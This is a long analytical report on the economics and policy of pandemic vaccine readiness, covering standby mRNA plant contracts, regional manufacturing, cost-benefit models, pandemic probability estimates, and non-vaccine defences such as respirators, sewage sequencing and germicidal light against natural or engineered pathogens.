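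For the Bundibugyo vaccine, Hilleman's plant will first make material for early trials. If those succeed, it could make up to 12 million doses a year, two for each of Singapore's 6 million people, though that figure may not hold for an mRNA flu vaccine. For anything larger, Hilleman would transfer the process to a bigger manufacturer in the region. Ong called this a possible approach to an unknown disease. BioNTech's decision to leave Singapore makes the local plant more valuable, but a new flu vaccine is several years from approval and would then have to compete with mFlusiva and cheap conventional shots. Until then the state is paying for research, which is how Moncef Slaoui proposed keeping his standby plant in practice.

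### Export limits and the supply gap

Export bans affected rich countries too in 2021. In March that year Italy, with the European Commission's agreement, stopped a shipment of 250,000 AstraZeneca doses to Australia, which gave Australian ministers an argument for a domestic plant. The same month India began holding back exports from the Serum Institute, COVAX's largest supplier, to deal with its own epidemic, and exports did not resume until the autumn. Unlike Australia, most African countries were not in a position to wait or buy doses elsewhere.

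Poorer regions still make few of their own vaccines. Regional manufacturers supply 29 per cent of the vaccines needed in Southeast Asia, 25 per cent in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 1 per cent in Africa, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Why regionalized vaccine manufacturing matters in aftermath of COVID-19* (2026). Those figures come from a status report by the Regionalized Vaccine Manufacturing Collaborative, which promotes local production. Only three manufacturers in the three regions make five or more vaccines at scale, and none is in Africa. The African Union wants the continent to make 60 per cent of its vaccines by 2040.

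Building a plant has been easier than finding customers. Aspen, a South African company, won the right to sell Johnson & Johnson's vaccine under its own brand but had received no orders by May 2022. Moderna planned a $500 million plant in Kenya but paused it in April 2024, after two years without new African orders for its COVID-19 vaccine. BioNTech's plant in Kigali, Rwanda, which would be the first commercial mRNA plant in Africa, was still under construction in early 2026. It has money from the European Investment Bank, the European Commission and CEPI, and was not among the sites that BioNTech said in May it would give up.

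### The WHO programme

In 2021 WHO and the Medicines Patent Pool, which negotiates access to patented medicines, set up a programme to spread mRNA technology to manufacturers in 15 low- and middle-income countries. The established companies would not share their know-how, so the partners had to develop their own process. *Investment Opportunities for mRNA Technology in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (de Jesus Lopes de Abreu, Mpande and colleagues, 2025) describes an analysis of what small plants of this kind would cost.

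| Type of plant | Cost to build and equip | Cost per dose of yearly capacity, on one shift |
|---|---|---|
| mRNA unit inside an existing vaccine plant | $5–10 million | $0.33–0.67 |
| Standalone mRNA plant | $15–20 million | $1.00–1.33 |
| Flexible plant that also makes other biological drugs | $80–112 million | $5.33–7.47 |

Each plant would make 200,000 mRNA doses in a normal year and could make 15 million with one shift of workers, or more with extra shifts. The costs exclude the DNA template and filling, which the analysts assumed the plants could buy from others. The flexible plant looks expensive in the last column partly because its other products do not count towards the doses.

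The analysts also estimated that if a pandemic began 3, 5 or 10 years later, the whole network might produce 350 million to 1.2 billion doses within 18 months of the declaration. The low estimate is close to what 15 plants would produce in that time at 15 million doses a year each, roughly 340 million. Reaching the high estimate would take more than three shifts at every plant, or larger and more automated equipment. At two doses each, 350 million doses would cover 175 million people, about one in nine Africans if all the doses went to Africa.

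In a normal year such a plant would use about 1 per cent of its one-shift capacity. If its staff and upkeep cost $3 million a year, that would be 20 cents a dose over 15 million doses but $15 a dose over 200,000, far more than a poor country pays for most vaccines. The partners know this and have formed research groups to develop mRNA vaccines against dengue, malaria, leishmaniasis and other diseases that large companies have neglected. These vaccines could eventually supply the routine work, but a plant has to stay open until one is approved. At the April 2024 meeting where officials presented the analysis, the Kenya BioVax Institute pointed out that new manufacturers need heavy investment before they have anything to sell, while governments want quick results. The International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank Group, suggested public loans that manufacturers would repay only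 if they succeeded.

### Money for capacity and money for doses

CEPI pays for capacity, as Germany does, but it mostly picks companies that already have other work. Its network has six partners: Aspen, the Institut Pasteur de Dakar in Senegal, the Serum Institute, Bio Farma in Indonesia, Bio-Manguinhos in Brazil and Samsung Biologics in South Korea. Together they cover mRNA, protein and viral-vector vaccines, though not every partner can yet make every type, and Aspen only fills vials. Under ten-year agreements, CEPI provides money and technical help, and the partners reserve part of their capacity for outbreaks. CEPI judges its success partly by the use of that capacity between pandemics.

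Samsung joined the CEPI network in early 2026 and promised access to up to 50 million finished doses, plus enough bulk protein for up to a billion more. That offer from one established company almost matches the WHO network's highest estimate. However, the bulk protein would still need to be put into vials, and the same capacity must also supply South Korea's own needs. The CEPI and WHO totals also overlap, since Bio-Manguinhos belongs to both networks.

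Gavi's African Vaccine Manufacturing Accelerator, launched in June 2024 with up to $1.2 billion over ten years, pays for vaccine instead. A manufacturer earns one payment when its vaccine receives WHO prequalification, the quality approval that UN buyers require, and a top-up on each dose it then sells through Gavi's tenders. This addresses the problem that ruined Aspen's plan, but a company earns nothing until it has finished its plant, proved its vaccine and satisfied a competent national regulator. Only 19 of the 97 countries in the regional status report have regulators that meet the international standard. The scheme averages at most $120 million a year, about a third of what Germany budgets for its three standby contracts, and Africa has 18 times as many people as Germany.

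### Is a small local plant worth the extra cost?

Critics of many small plants object that they cost more per dose. A standalone plant of the WHO type costs $1.00 to $1.33 per dose of yearly capacity. On Kis and Rizvi's figures, a 30-litre line costs about 6 cents per dose of capacity for 30-microgram doses and 20 cents for 100-microgram doses, so the small plant is roughly 5 to 20 times as expensive to build. The ratio is approximate because the WHO figures do not specify the amount of RNA per dose. Critics can also point to the Serum Institute, whose very large volumes keep its prices among the lowest in the world.

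Frederik Kristensen, who heads the Regionalized Vaccine Manufacturing Collaborative, accepts that governments will have to pay more in the short term. He argues that this is justified because regions without their own plants wait longest when countries restrict exports, and people die during the delay. The extra building cost is also small, since even $1.33 spread over ten years is 13 cents per dose-year, a fraction of the German fee. Keeping staff employed on 200,000 doses a year is a larger burden than the building cost.

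That favours putting mRNA units inside existing vaccine factories. Such units are the cheapest to build, and sales of the factory's other vaccines already pay for most of the quality staff, the inspections and usually a filling line. But Africa, which has the weakest access, has few such factories.

Local plants are also an insecure source of vaccine for neighbouring countries, because the host government can block exports. The Serum Institute is in a poorer country, India, whose decision to keep its doses at home cut COVAX's supply more than any rich country's export ban did. A plant in Senegal would protect Senegal, but its neighbours would depend on the Senegalese government allowing exports. Spreading capacity over several countries makes it less likely that one government's decision stops all supply, and contracts with priority clauses help if governments honour them.

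Countries can block exports of vaccine ingredients as easily as exports of vaccine. Britain buys critical components of mRNA vaccines almost exclusively from China, according to the Tony Blair Institute. A plant in Dakar or Kigali would have to import most of the same materials and would have less money to outbid other buyers. For a plant making 15 million doses of 30 micrograms a year, a three-month stock of ingredients and supplies would cost about $2.4 million at Kis and Rizvi's prices, which is small compared with the cost of the building. But a plant making 200,000 doses a year would use only about 1 per cent of that stock in three months, so most of it would expire before it could be used.

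## Is standby capacity worth its cost?

Even a plant with steady routine work needs public money for the capacity it keeps free, and most years bring no pandemic. Whether the spending pays depends on the odds of a pandemic, the time the plant would save and the damage each month does. A short formula combines them:

yearly net value = p × m × L × a − C

Here p is the yearly chance of a pandemic the capacity is suited to, and m is the number of months by which the capacity brings vaccination forward. L is the loss the pandemic causes each month, a is the share of that loss that vaccination averts, and C is the yearly cost of the scheme.

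As an illustration, suppose a pandemic costs the world $500 billion a month, vaccination averts 30 per cent of that loss, and the scheme brings vaccination forward by one month. The scheme then saves $150 billion per pandemic. If it costs $2 billion a year, it breaks even when the yearly chance of a suitable pandemic is about 1.3 per cent, or one every 75 years. The table changes one number at a time.

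| Change to the illustration | Net value per year if the chance is 1% | Net value per year if the chance is 2.5% | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$0.5 billion | $1.8 billion | 1.3% |
| Three months gained | $2.5 billion | $9.3 billion | 0.4% |
| No time gained, because doses wait for trial results | −$2 billion | −$2 billion | Never |
| Loss of $1 trillion a month | $1 billion | $5.5 billion | 0.7% |
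| Vaccination averts only a tenth of the loss | −$1.5 billion | −$0.8 billion | 4% |
| Scheme costs $5 billion a year | −$3.5 billion | −$1.3 billion | 3.3% |

### How likely is a pandemic?

Published estimates of the yearly chance of a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19 range from about 1 to 3.3 per cent, and the break-even point in the illustration falls within that range.

The lowest estimate comes from Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*. They used a record of 476 epidemics since 1600, of which 271 have figures for deaths and duration. Because the balance between small and large epidemics has been fairly stable since then, they used the long record to estimate how often an epidemic becomes a catastrophe, and the last 20 years to estimate how often epidemics now start. Combining the two gives a pandemic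 on the scale of COVID-19 once in 105 years. But only seven of those 20 years had a detectable epidemic, so the true rate could plausibly be half as high or nearly twice as high.

Other researchers simulate how diseases emerge and spread, including through travel between regions. *Global health 2050* uses a study of this kind to estimate almost a one in four chance in the coming decade, or about 2.6 per cent a year. It also estimates that future respiratory pandemics will kill an average of 2.5 million people a year, 1.6 million of them from influenza. The Tony Blair Institute cites a figure of 2.5 to 3.3 per cent a year from Britain's National Risk Register, or roughly even odds over 25 years.

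The p in the formula is smaller than any of these figures because it also includes the chance that the vaccine works. If an mRNA reserve had a 64 per cent chance of producing a good vaccine, as in the earlier invented example, a 2.5 per cent chance of a pandemic would become 1.6 per cent, and a 1 per cent chance would become 0.64 per cent. On the other hand, the historical record contains no pandemic known to come from an engineered pathogen, so an estimate based on it leaves that risk out.

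### What early capacity was worth in 2021

In *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) estimated the value of the factories coming into use early in the vaccination campaign. They modelled how quickly different amounts of capacity would vaccinate 70 per cent of the world, assuming half the capacity opened in January 2021 and the rest in April. They measured capacity in courses, meaning all the doses one person needs.

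*Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* bases its estimate of the pandemic's monthly loss on the International Monetary Fund's forecast of lost output, which came to $500 billion a month. It doubles that to $1 trillion to allow for deaths, illness and lost schooling. This is cautious, since its supplementary materials scale up two broader estimates for the United States to the whole world and get $2.6 trillion and $3.5 trillion a month.

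| World capacity (billion courses a year) | Benefit over two years | Added by the last billion | Months to vaccinate 70% of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.5 trillion | $10.5 trillion | 66 |
| 2 | $15.0 trillion | $4.5 trillion | 34 |
| 3 | $17.4 trillion | $2.4 trillion | 23 |
| 4 | $18.8 trillion | $1.4 trillion | 18 |
| 5 | $19.7 trillion | $0.9 trillion | 14 |

In the central case, capacity for three billion courses is worth an average of $5,800 per course. Each further billion adds roughly half as much value as the one before. Even so, capacity for a fourth billion would have been worth $576 billion if it had opened as late as July 2021, and $989 billion if it had opened in April.

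These results allow a rough check on the 0.3 in the illustration. If all three billion courses of capacity had been ready in January, the world would have reached 70 per cent a month and a half sooner and gained $1.3 trillion, or nearly 0.9 of the monthly loss for each month gained. The extra billion opening in April would have brought that date forward by five months but gained only $989 billion, or about 0.2 of the monthly loss for each month. Early doses go to old people and health workers, and in this model vaccinating the first quarter of a country averts 40 to 60 per cent of its harm. Late doses mostly reach poorer countries, where a month of pandemic counts for little because the model divides the world's losses according to national income. If a death matters equally everywhere, late doses are worth more than the model estimates.

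The model also has a serious weakness that probably makes its $17.4 trillion figure too high. It assumes that all harm stops once 70 per cent of people are vaccinated, but Omicron spread easily among vaccinated people. The value of speed is less uncertain, because it depends mainly on the monthly loss. By the same method, a vaccine that is 70 per cent effective is worth as much as one that is 95 per cent effective but arrives two months later.

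### Building ahead for the whole world

Standby capacity costs money even in years without a pandemic, which Glennerster and colleagues had to count and Castillo and colleagues did not. Glennerster and colleagues first estimated the average annual cost of future pandemics by combining the odds of pandemics of every size with the deaths, lost output and lost schooling that each size causes. They valued each death at $1.3 million, based on what people worldwide will pay to reduce their risk of dying, and reached a total of $712 billion a year. Deaths make up 73 per cent of the total, lost output 16 per cent and lost schooling 11 per cent. Under other assumptions, the total ranges from about $350 billion to more than $2.1 trillion a year.

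They then estimated that a programme to let the world vaccinate 70 per cent of its people within six months would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards. *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, a later review chapter by Glennerster, Che and colleagues, reports that the programme would create capacity for 24 billion doses a year beyond routine needs. Compared with waiting for a pandemic and then building as fast as possible, the programme would cut the time to finish vaccination by more than half and bring a net gain of over $500 billion in present value (future sums discounted by 4 per cent a year). If saving lives were the only benefit counted, it would cost about $4,000 for each year of life saved, a third of world income per person.

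At the same 4 per cent rate, the programme costs about $7.4 billion a year, including interest on the initial $60 billion. It therefore pays for itself if it averts 1 per cent of expected pandemic losses. The chapter puts the benefits at $539 billion in averted losses and $32 billion in emergency spending saved, equivalent to about $23 billion a year, or 3 per cent of the losses. Subtracting costs of $185 billion from the total benefits of $571 billion leaves a gain of $386 billion, which is still large but less than the published figure. The published figure may assume that the upkeep payments stop at some point.

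The result depends on a low price. Spreading $7.4 billion over 24 billion doses gives 31 cents per dose-year, less than a quarter of what Germany pays. At the German price, the same capacity would cost about €34 billion a year, more than the benefits. At the EU's price, assuming its budget is yearly, the capacity would cost about €12 billion a year and the benefits would still exceed the cost. A global scheme would probably get better terms than Germany did, because it could reserve whole production lines. But nobody has yet bought standby capacity on close to that scale, so the 31 cents is a projection.

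### One country paying alone

A government that pays for its own scheme usually counts only its own gains. The United States would gain $61 billion, or $183 per person, from a programme able to vaccinate 70 per cent of its people in six months, and Brazil would gain $15 billion, or $70 per person. These gains are large enough to justify acting alone. But a country that builds capacity in advance competes less for vaccine in an emergency, which helps countries that built none. Each government therefore has a reason to let others pay, and Glennerster and colleagues conclude that full participation probably needs an international agreement.

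Europe's expected pandemic losses are also large compared with its spending. *The Value of Pandemic Preparedness*, a set of slides by Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2022), gives a draft estimate of about $130 billion a year for the EU's share. The €160 million budget for the EU's standby contracts would pay off if it averted a little over 0.1 per cent of one year's expected losses.

Germany's contracts are harder to justify under the formula. Germany accounts for about 4 per cent of world output, so its share of a $500 billion monthly loss would be $20 billion. If vaccination averts 0.3 of that, each month gained is worth $6 billion. The three remaining contracts cost about $390 million a year. To break even, they have to bring vaccination forward by 2.6 months if the yearly chance of a suitable pandemic is 2.5 per cent, and by 6.5 months if it is 1 per cent. Using the broader $1 trillion loss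 halves both figures. A gain of two or three months is plausible if Germany would otherwise have to wait for foreign doses, but much less plausible if BioNTech would have served Germany early anyway.

The contracts should therefore be judged on the months gained and the odds, which are uncertain by a factor of at least two or three. The cost is better known and, for the world as a whole, matters least, although at German prices it can decide whether the contracts are worthwhile.

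A country can gain months at others' expense. The review chapter by Glennerster and colleagues distinguishes contracts that add capacity from contracts that only reserve it. If the plant would have existed anyway, a reservation moves the buyer ahead of others in the queue, with no gain for the world as a whole. If the fee keeps open a plant that would have closed, other countries can use it once the buyer has enough. By that standard, the worst outcome is paying a manufacturer whose plant closes anyway, because the buyer gets neither a place in the queue nor extra doses.

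### Models of a faster vaccine

The review *100-Day Mission for Future Pandemic Vaccines* reports modelling of a scenario in which the world had a COVID-19 vaccine within 100 days and countries kept the restrictions they actually used. In that scenario, about 8.3 million deaths were averted, most of them in low- and middle-income countries. The modellers valued the years of life saved at $14.35 trillion. When they also assumed more manufacturing capacity and stronger health systems, the number of deaths averted rose to 11 million.

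About three-quarters of the gain comes from having the vaccine sooner, and a quarter from making and delivering more of it. That quarter combines the effects of factories and clinics, and it is unclear how much of the 2.7 million is due to factories alone. The gain from having the vaccine sooner also depends on factories, since a vaccine authorised on day 100 saves few people if the doses don't yet exist.

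The Tony Blair Institute commissioned a model of Britain from the research consultancy Public First. It simulates a pandemic like COVID-19 in ten years' time and compares today's spending on vaccine preparedness with levels 25 per cent higher and lower.

| Change from 2020 outcome | 25% less spending | 25% more spending |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 10% more | 2% fewer |
| Hospital admissions | 15% more | 4% fewer |
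| Deaths | 23% more | 5% fewer |
| Government borrowing | 75% more | About 10% less |
| Lost economic output | Almost 90% more | About 8% less |

The lopsided result fits the diminishing returns that Castillo and colleagues found, and it supports keeping existing capacity more strongly than expanding it. The institute reports a threefold return on the extra spending, but its model assumes that a pandemic happens. If the threefold return rests on that assumption, it has to be multiplied by the chance of a pandemic within the ten years, which is 22 to 28 per cent by the institute's own estimate. The expected return would then be 67 to 85 pence per pound, before counting any later pandemic. The spending also covers research and trials as well as factories, so the model gives little indication of how much of the benefit comes from a standby plant.

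### Why companies don't build it themselves

Companies have too little incentive to keep spare vaccine plants ready, because early doses may be worth hundreds of dollars a course to society but sell for much less. Castillo and colleagues found that manufacturers were charging $6 to $40 a course. Suppose an idle mRNA line costs $50 million a year to keep ready and would earn its owner $3 billion in profit from a billion doses in a pandemic. If the chance of a pandemic is 1 per cent a year, the expected profit is $30 million a year, so the company would lose money by keeping the line. A billion doses are 500 million two-dose courses. Even at $576 each, they would be worth $288 billion to the world, or $2.9 billion a year at the same odds, which is nearly 60 times the cost of the line.

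Part of the gap exists in ordinary years too. Vaccinated people protect their neighbours and help keep local businesses open, but they won't pay extra for these benefits. People also tend to pay more for treatment when they are ill than for protection beforehand.

Governments come under pressure not to let companies profit from a crisis, which further weakens companies' incentive to invest. Athey, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics*, argue that firms are therefore unlikely to invest at the scale or speed that would be best for society. Suppliers face the same problem. A maker of vials or lipids that doubles its plant for one emergency needs very high prices during the emergency to recover the money, and public opinion may not allow them. The University of Chicago's Development Innovation Lab recommends subsidising large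 plants and their inputs in advance, instead of letting companies charge more in a crisis.

A fixed price per dose gives a company little reason to build for speed. It earns the same for 100 million doses whether it delivers them in three months or twelve, and a smaller plant is cheaper to build. Penalties for late delivery don't solve this, because a penalty equal to the harm from the delay would bankrupt most firms. Castillo and colleagues therefore want governments to contract for capacity as well as doses, and to pay for that capacity before anyone knows whether the vaccine works.

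### Trials and uptake as the real limit

Critics can point to the 2026 Ebola outbreak, when 620,000 doses waited four months for a trial and m in the formula was zero. It would also be zero in any pandemic whose trials last long enough for manufacturers to convert ordinary plants.

Vaccine was in short supply in 2021. Researchers cited in the review chapter estimate that producing COVID-19 vaccine at risk, before it was approved, brought it forward by about three months and averted $1.6 trillion of harm. In their model, raising that early capacity from 6 billion to 14 billion doses a year would have more than doubled the benefit. Faster trials would make standby plants more valuable, since manufacturers would have less time to convert other plants. Until trials get faster, paying for standby plants is less useful than investing in trials.

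Low uptake weakens the case for standby capacity because vaccination averts less of the harm and an extra production line saves less time. For a country of 330 million people, one of the modelled 30-litre lines needs about 7.3 months to make two 30-microgram doses for everyone, and a second line shortens that by 3.7 months. If only half the population wants the vaccine, one line finishes in 3.7 months and a second saves only 1.8 months.

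According to the same chapter, supply limited vaccination more than demand did in most countries in 2021, and people in poorer countries were less hesitant than people in rich ones. More than 90 per cent of British adults had taken at least one dose by the middle of that year, but the Tony Blair Institute doubts that Britain could repeat this. The health service made room by postponing routine care, and it now has more than 100,000 clinical vacancies. Only about 37.5 per cent of its staff took the flu vaccine in 2023–24, which is worrying even for a routine vaccine, because patients ask staff for advice.

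A vaccine can be worth a lot even if only some people take it. *The potential epidemiologic, clinical, and economic value of a universal coronavirus vaccine* simulated the spread of the COVID-19 virus through the American population. In the simulation, a vaccine against all coronaviruses would save money even if it were 10 per cent effective and 10 per cent of people received it. That vaccine is ready before the outbreak, which a standby plant cannot match, so the finding is better evidence for the value of low coverage than for standby plants. In Castillo and colleagues' model, vaccinating the first quarter of the population brings about half of the benefit, provided those vaccinated are the people most at risk.

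### Plants that fail

Most of these models assume that a standby plant will work when it is needed. The COVID-19 supply forecasts that Shafira and McDonnell described made similar assumptions and proved too optimistic.

Glennerster and colleagues included spare capacity in their programme to allow for failed vaccines and hesitancy. With expected benefits of $571 billion and costs of $185 billion, the programme would break even if it delivered about a third of those benefits. The usual shortfall of 40 to 60 per cent would still leave a gain, but losing about three in four doses, as Emergent's Baltimore plant did, would produce a net loss. In the small illustration at the start, a one in four chance that the plant works raises the break-even chance of a pandemic from 1.3 to 5.3 per cent, well above any of the published estimates. Inspections and practice batches are therefore among the best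 uses of the budget, even though they raise the price of each dose-year.

### Other uses for the money

The hardest objection to answer with the existing studies is that the same money might do more elsewhere. Detecting a virus a month sooner also brings vaccination forward by a month, and it gives hospitals and border authorities an extra month to prepare. Masks and protective equipment work even against a virus with no vaccine. In a large trial in Bangladesh, cited in the review chapter, giving villagers free surgical masks cut symptomatic infections by about 11 per cent, although many people did not wear them. Better ventilation would reduce colds and flu every winter, including in years when a standby plant brings no benefit.

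The closest alternative to standby capacity is a stockpile of a broadly protective vaccine. *Quantifying the impact of a broadly protective sarbecovirus vaccine* modelled a stored vaccine against sarbecoviruses, which include the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19. Vaccinating the contacts of each case, together with rapid isolation and quarantine, could contain a virus like the one that causes SARS. It could not contain one that spreads like COVID-19, but vaccinating people at high risk would still save many of them. If a vaccine specific to the new virus took 250 days, the stored one could cut deaths in an average upper-middle-income country by more than half, according to CEPI's *New study shows all-in-one coronavirus vaccines could save millions of lives*. No such vaccine is licensed yet, and it would not protect against influenza, which *Global health 2050* expects to cause almost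 two-thirds of deaths from respiratory pandemics.

Surveillance, masks and ventilation mostly help in the months before a new vaccine exists, so they add to standby capacity more than they replace it. Each extra billion courses of capacity is worth about half as much as the last, so a government that already has some capacity should usually spend its next dollar on whatever it has neglected. Researchers have rarely compared all these options in the same model, so the best way to split spending among them is uncertain. Glennerster and colleagues' estimate that standby capacity costs $4,000 per year of life saved at least provides a benchmark for the alternatives.

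## Would the vaccines arrive in time against an engineered pathogen?

In the months before a vaccine arrives, an engineered pathogen, one that people have deliberately altered, could do far more damage than COVID-19 did. No pandemic is known to have begun with one, so the evidence comes from scenarios, calculations and comparisons with natural epidemics.

### How a deliberate release could differ

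Natural pandemics usually begin in one place. SARS-CoV-2 spread first in a single city, and most countries had some weeks before their own epidemics took off. An attacker could start outbreaks on several continents at about the same time. Closing borders would then gain little time, and few countries could learn from an earlier outbreak elsewhere.

The pathogen might also spread faster than its natural relatives. It might even infect people who are immune to them, in which case vaccines stockpiled against those relatives might work poorly.

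A pathogen with a long silent phase would be harder to deal with. Untreated HIV typically takes eight to ten years to cause severe illness, and the virus had been spreading for decades before scientists discovered it in the 1980s. If a pathogen like that spread through the air, it could infect most of the world before anyone knew to start making a vaccine, and vaccines rarely help people who are already infected.

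An attacker could also wait until the first vaccine was in use and then release a changed version of the pathogen. Omicron, which evolved naturally, had a similar effect in late 2021. Several pathogens might also appear at once, and the plants would then have to divide their output. The four modelled lines could supply the United States with one vaccine in just under two months, but would need about nine months to supply it with five.

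### A hundred days of doubling

Suppose health authorities detect a new pathogen when 1,000 people are infected, and a vaccine is ready 100 days later, the target of the 100 Days Mission. If infections double every T days, the number of infections t days after detection is 1,000 × 2^(t/T). The formula ignores the slowdown as a pathogen runs out of people to infect, so the largest figures are upper limits.

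| Infections double every | Infections after 50 days | Infections after 100 days | Time until half the world is infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12,000 | 140,000 | 10 months |
| 7 days | 140,000 | 20 million | 5 months |
| 4 days | 5.8 million | More than the world's population | 3 months |

If infections double every 14 days, a vaccine ready on day 100 would arrive early enough that health workers could still hope to vaccinate the contacts of most known cases. If infections double every 7 days, about one person in 400 worldwide has been infected by day 100. The vaccine could protect nearly everyone else if the doses were already in stock, but if factories began production only on day 100, infections would grow 140-fold in the next 50 days. If infections double every 4 days, the pandemic is largely over before the vaccine arrives.

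Omicron belongs near the bottom of the table. It infected about a quarter of Americans and as much as half of Europe within 100 days of its sequencing in November 2021, according to *Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022). If the United States had between 10 and 1,000 infections at the start of that period, infections doubled every four to six days on average.

Releasing a pathogen in many places would make it harder for vaccines to arrive in time. If this left ten times as many people infected at detection, the epidemic would be 3.3 doublings further along. That would be equivalent to the vaccine arriving 23 days later with a 7-day doubling time, or 13 days later with a 4-day one.

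Slowing the spread can help more than speeding up the vaccine. Lengthening the doubling time from 7 to 14 days cuts infections on day 100 from 20 million to 140,000. Without slowing the spread, developers would have to deliver the vaccine by day 50 to reach people while infections were still that low.

China's experience suggests how much controls can slow a virus. Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues (2023), in *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, cite estimates that each Omicron case there infected 1.57 other people in late 2022, while strict controls were failing, and 3.13 after the government lifted them. Depending on the model, infections under the controls would have grown 2.5 to 3.7 times more slowly. That would lengthen a 4-day doubling time to 10 to 15 days, so 1,000 infections would grow to between 100,000 and 1 million in 100 days instead of reaching everyone. Even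 controls that failed to stop the virus could have made a vaccine that arrived in 100 days useful. But few governments could enforce such strict rules, and people under lockdown still need food, water and power.

### Esvelt's argument

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks governments rely too heavily on medicine. He expects more people to become able to start a pandemic as biotechnology becomes cheaper and more widely understood. Omicron spread too fast for any plausible vaccine schedule even though it began in one region, and a virus released in several airports would spread faster still. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called plans for a 100-day vaccine "much too slow" for that case. He adds that attackers could design pathogens to evade publicly known vaccines and drugs, and that HIV still has no vaccine. He concludes that the only reliable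 defence is one that prevents infection by any pathogen.

More than two-thirds of the money requested for the American Pandemic Preparedness Plan, a federal proposal, was for biomedicine. Esvelt would put much more into protective equipment for essential workers, routine genetic sequencing to detect new pathogens, and germicidal light.

In their 2023 paper, Gopal, Esvelt and two colleagues describe two kinds of catastrophe. In a "wildfire" pandemic, a pathogen at least as contagious as Omicron kills more than a fifth of the people it infects. So many essential workers die or stay at home that the supply of food, water, power and policing breaks down. Fear could cause this even if the workers' risk were low. In a "stealth" pandemic, a pathogen with mild early symptoms infects most of humanity and causes death or disability years later. They conclude that rapid vaccines and disposable N95 masks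 would fail against both.

That conclusion applies to the worst cases, which they chose to test civilisation's defences. They found only one disease in four thousand years, smallpox, that was lethal enough and perhaps contagious enough to count as a wildfire, and they put the chance of a natural one at no more than 0.1 per cent a year. Their estimates for deliberate release depend on guesses, drawn from a few historical cases, about how many people have both the motive and the skill. An engineered pathogen could also be much less extreme, and if cases doubled every one or two weeks, a fast vaccine would save many lives.

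The comparison with Omicron is also biased in favour of Esvelt's argument. When Omicron spread, many people were vaccinated and regarded the virus as mild, so they kept meeting each other. People facing a virus that killed one patient in five would probably stay at home without being told. A wildfire pandemic would then spread more slowly than its contagiousness suggests, though essential workers would remain exposed.

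Early detection would give vaccine makers a better chance against a stealth pathogen, because its harm would be years away and trials could count infections using blood tests instead of waiting for illness. Persuading people to act would be harder. Gopal and colleagues doubt that elected officials would impose costly measures when nobody was in hospital, and many healthy people would see no reason to accept a new vaccine. They propose recruiting respected scientists and doctors in advance who could assess the threat within days and publicly confirm that it is real.

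### Respirators, sequencing and light

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran the biosecurity programme at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a similar case in *The Four Pillars* (2025). His plan puts protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and surfaces, and early detection first. Vaccines and drugs come fourth, to be developed once scientists know what the threat is. He believes that medical defences could in principle work against any pathogen, and that the first three measures would keep society running until those defences were ready. He told 80,000 Hours that the first three are "surprisingly affordable" and would give time for the more expensive ones.

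The respirator costs in the table are Snyder-Beattie's, and those for sequencing and light are Esvelt's from 2022.

| Measure | When it starts to help | Estimated cost | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable respirators for essential workers | Within a day or so of a warning, if stored nearby | $0.5–2 billion once, for 30–40 million Americans | Whether untrained people wear them well |
| Sequencing sewage at travel hubs | Before doctors notice an outbreak | Up to $1 billion a year for every US port of entry; tens of millions for a basic global network | How many people must be infected before it gives a signal |
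| Germicidal light | As soon as it is installed | $10,000–20,000 a year per 100 square metres | How much it reduces infection in daily life |
| Standby vaccine plants | After 100 days at the earliest | €336 million a year for Germany's 240 million doses of yearly capacity | Whether trials finish in time and the vaccine works |

The respirators in the table are elastomeric, with a rubber-like facepiece and replaceable filters. They keep for more than ten years, so even $2 billion comes to $200 million a year over a decade, less than Germany pays for its three vaccine contracts. The lower figure of $500 million requires a price below $17 each, about a third of the $50 that Snyder-Beattie uses elsewhere, though some overseas manufacturers claim to sell them for under $5. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators in Increasing Respiratory Protection*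 (2024) adds that a hospital with reusable respirators is less exposed to shortages of disposable masks.

Biosecurity researchers disagree about how well these respirators protect wearers. Snyder-Beattie says they block at least 99 per cent of incoming particles. Gopal and colleagues think most people would not get even a tenfold reduction in exposure without individual fitting, which is impractical for millions of workers. They want powered respirators that blow clean air into a loose hood or mask, at a target price of about $200. Snyder-Beattie puts the price of existing models at $600 to $2,500.

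The difference matters most for a worker surrounded by people without masks. If both people wear respirators that also filter the air they breathe out, the protection multiplies, so two respirators that each cut exposure tenfold would together cut it a hundredfold. A trial with untrained workers would settle much of this dispute and cost little compared with a stockpile.

RAND (2025), an American research organisation, also studied how well physical defences could protect civilians in worst-case attacks. Its researchers described their analysis as neither precise nor conclusive and recommended more detailed work.

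Sequencing laboratories would read all the genetic material in sewage, for example from arriving aircraft, and look for any sequence that is becoming exponentially more common, without needing to know the pathogen in advance. Snyder-Beattie's target is to recognise a threat at least a month before most people would have caught it, even if infections double every three days. In his simple model, that means detecting it when 0.1 per cent of the world, or about 8 million people, has been infected.

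A month's warning is enough to hand out respirators but not to make a vaccine. If 8 million people were already infected instead of 1,000, more than a billion would be infected in the next 100 days, even if infections doubled only every 14 days. Standby plants therefore need much earlier detection than respirator stockpiles do.

Germicidal light could slow a pathogen before anyone had detected it. Ultraviolet light of about 222 nanometres kills viruses and bacteria but barely penetrates the outer layer of the skin or eyes. Gopal and colleagues report that the amount allowed in North American workplaces can inactivate 90 per cent of airborne viruses within a minute, about nine times the effect of an aircraft's ventilation. When Esvelt wrote in 2022, nobody had tested how far this reduces transmission between people. He suggested installing lamps at many sites of one organisation, switching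 on a random half, and comparing infections over a year. He thought efficient lamps would require LEDs at least 50 times better than those available. If the lamps worked, employers would have a reason to buy them even without a pandemic, since common infections cost the United States around $300 billion a year.

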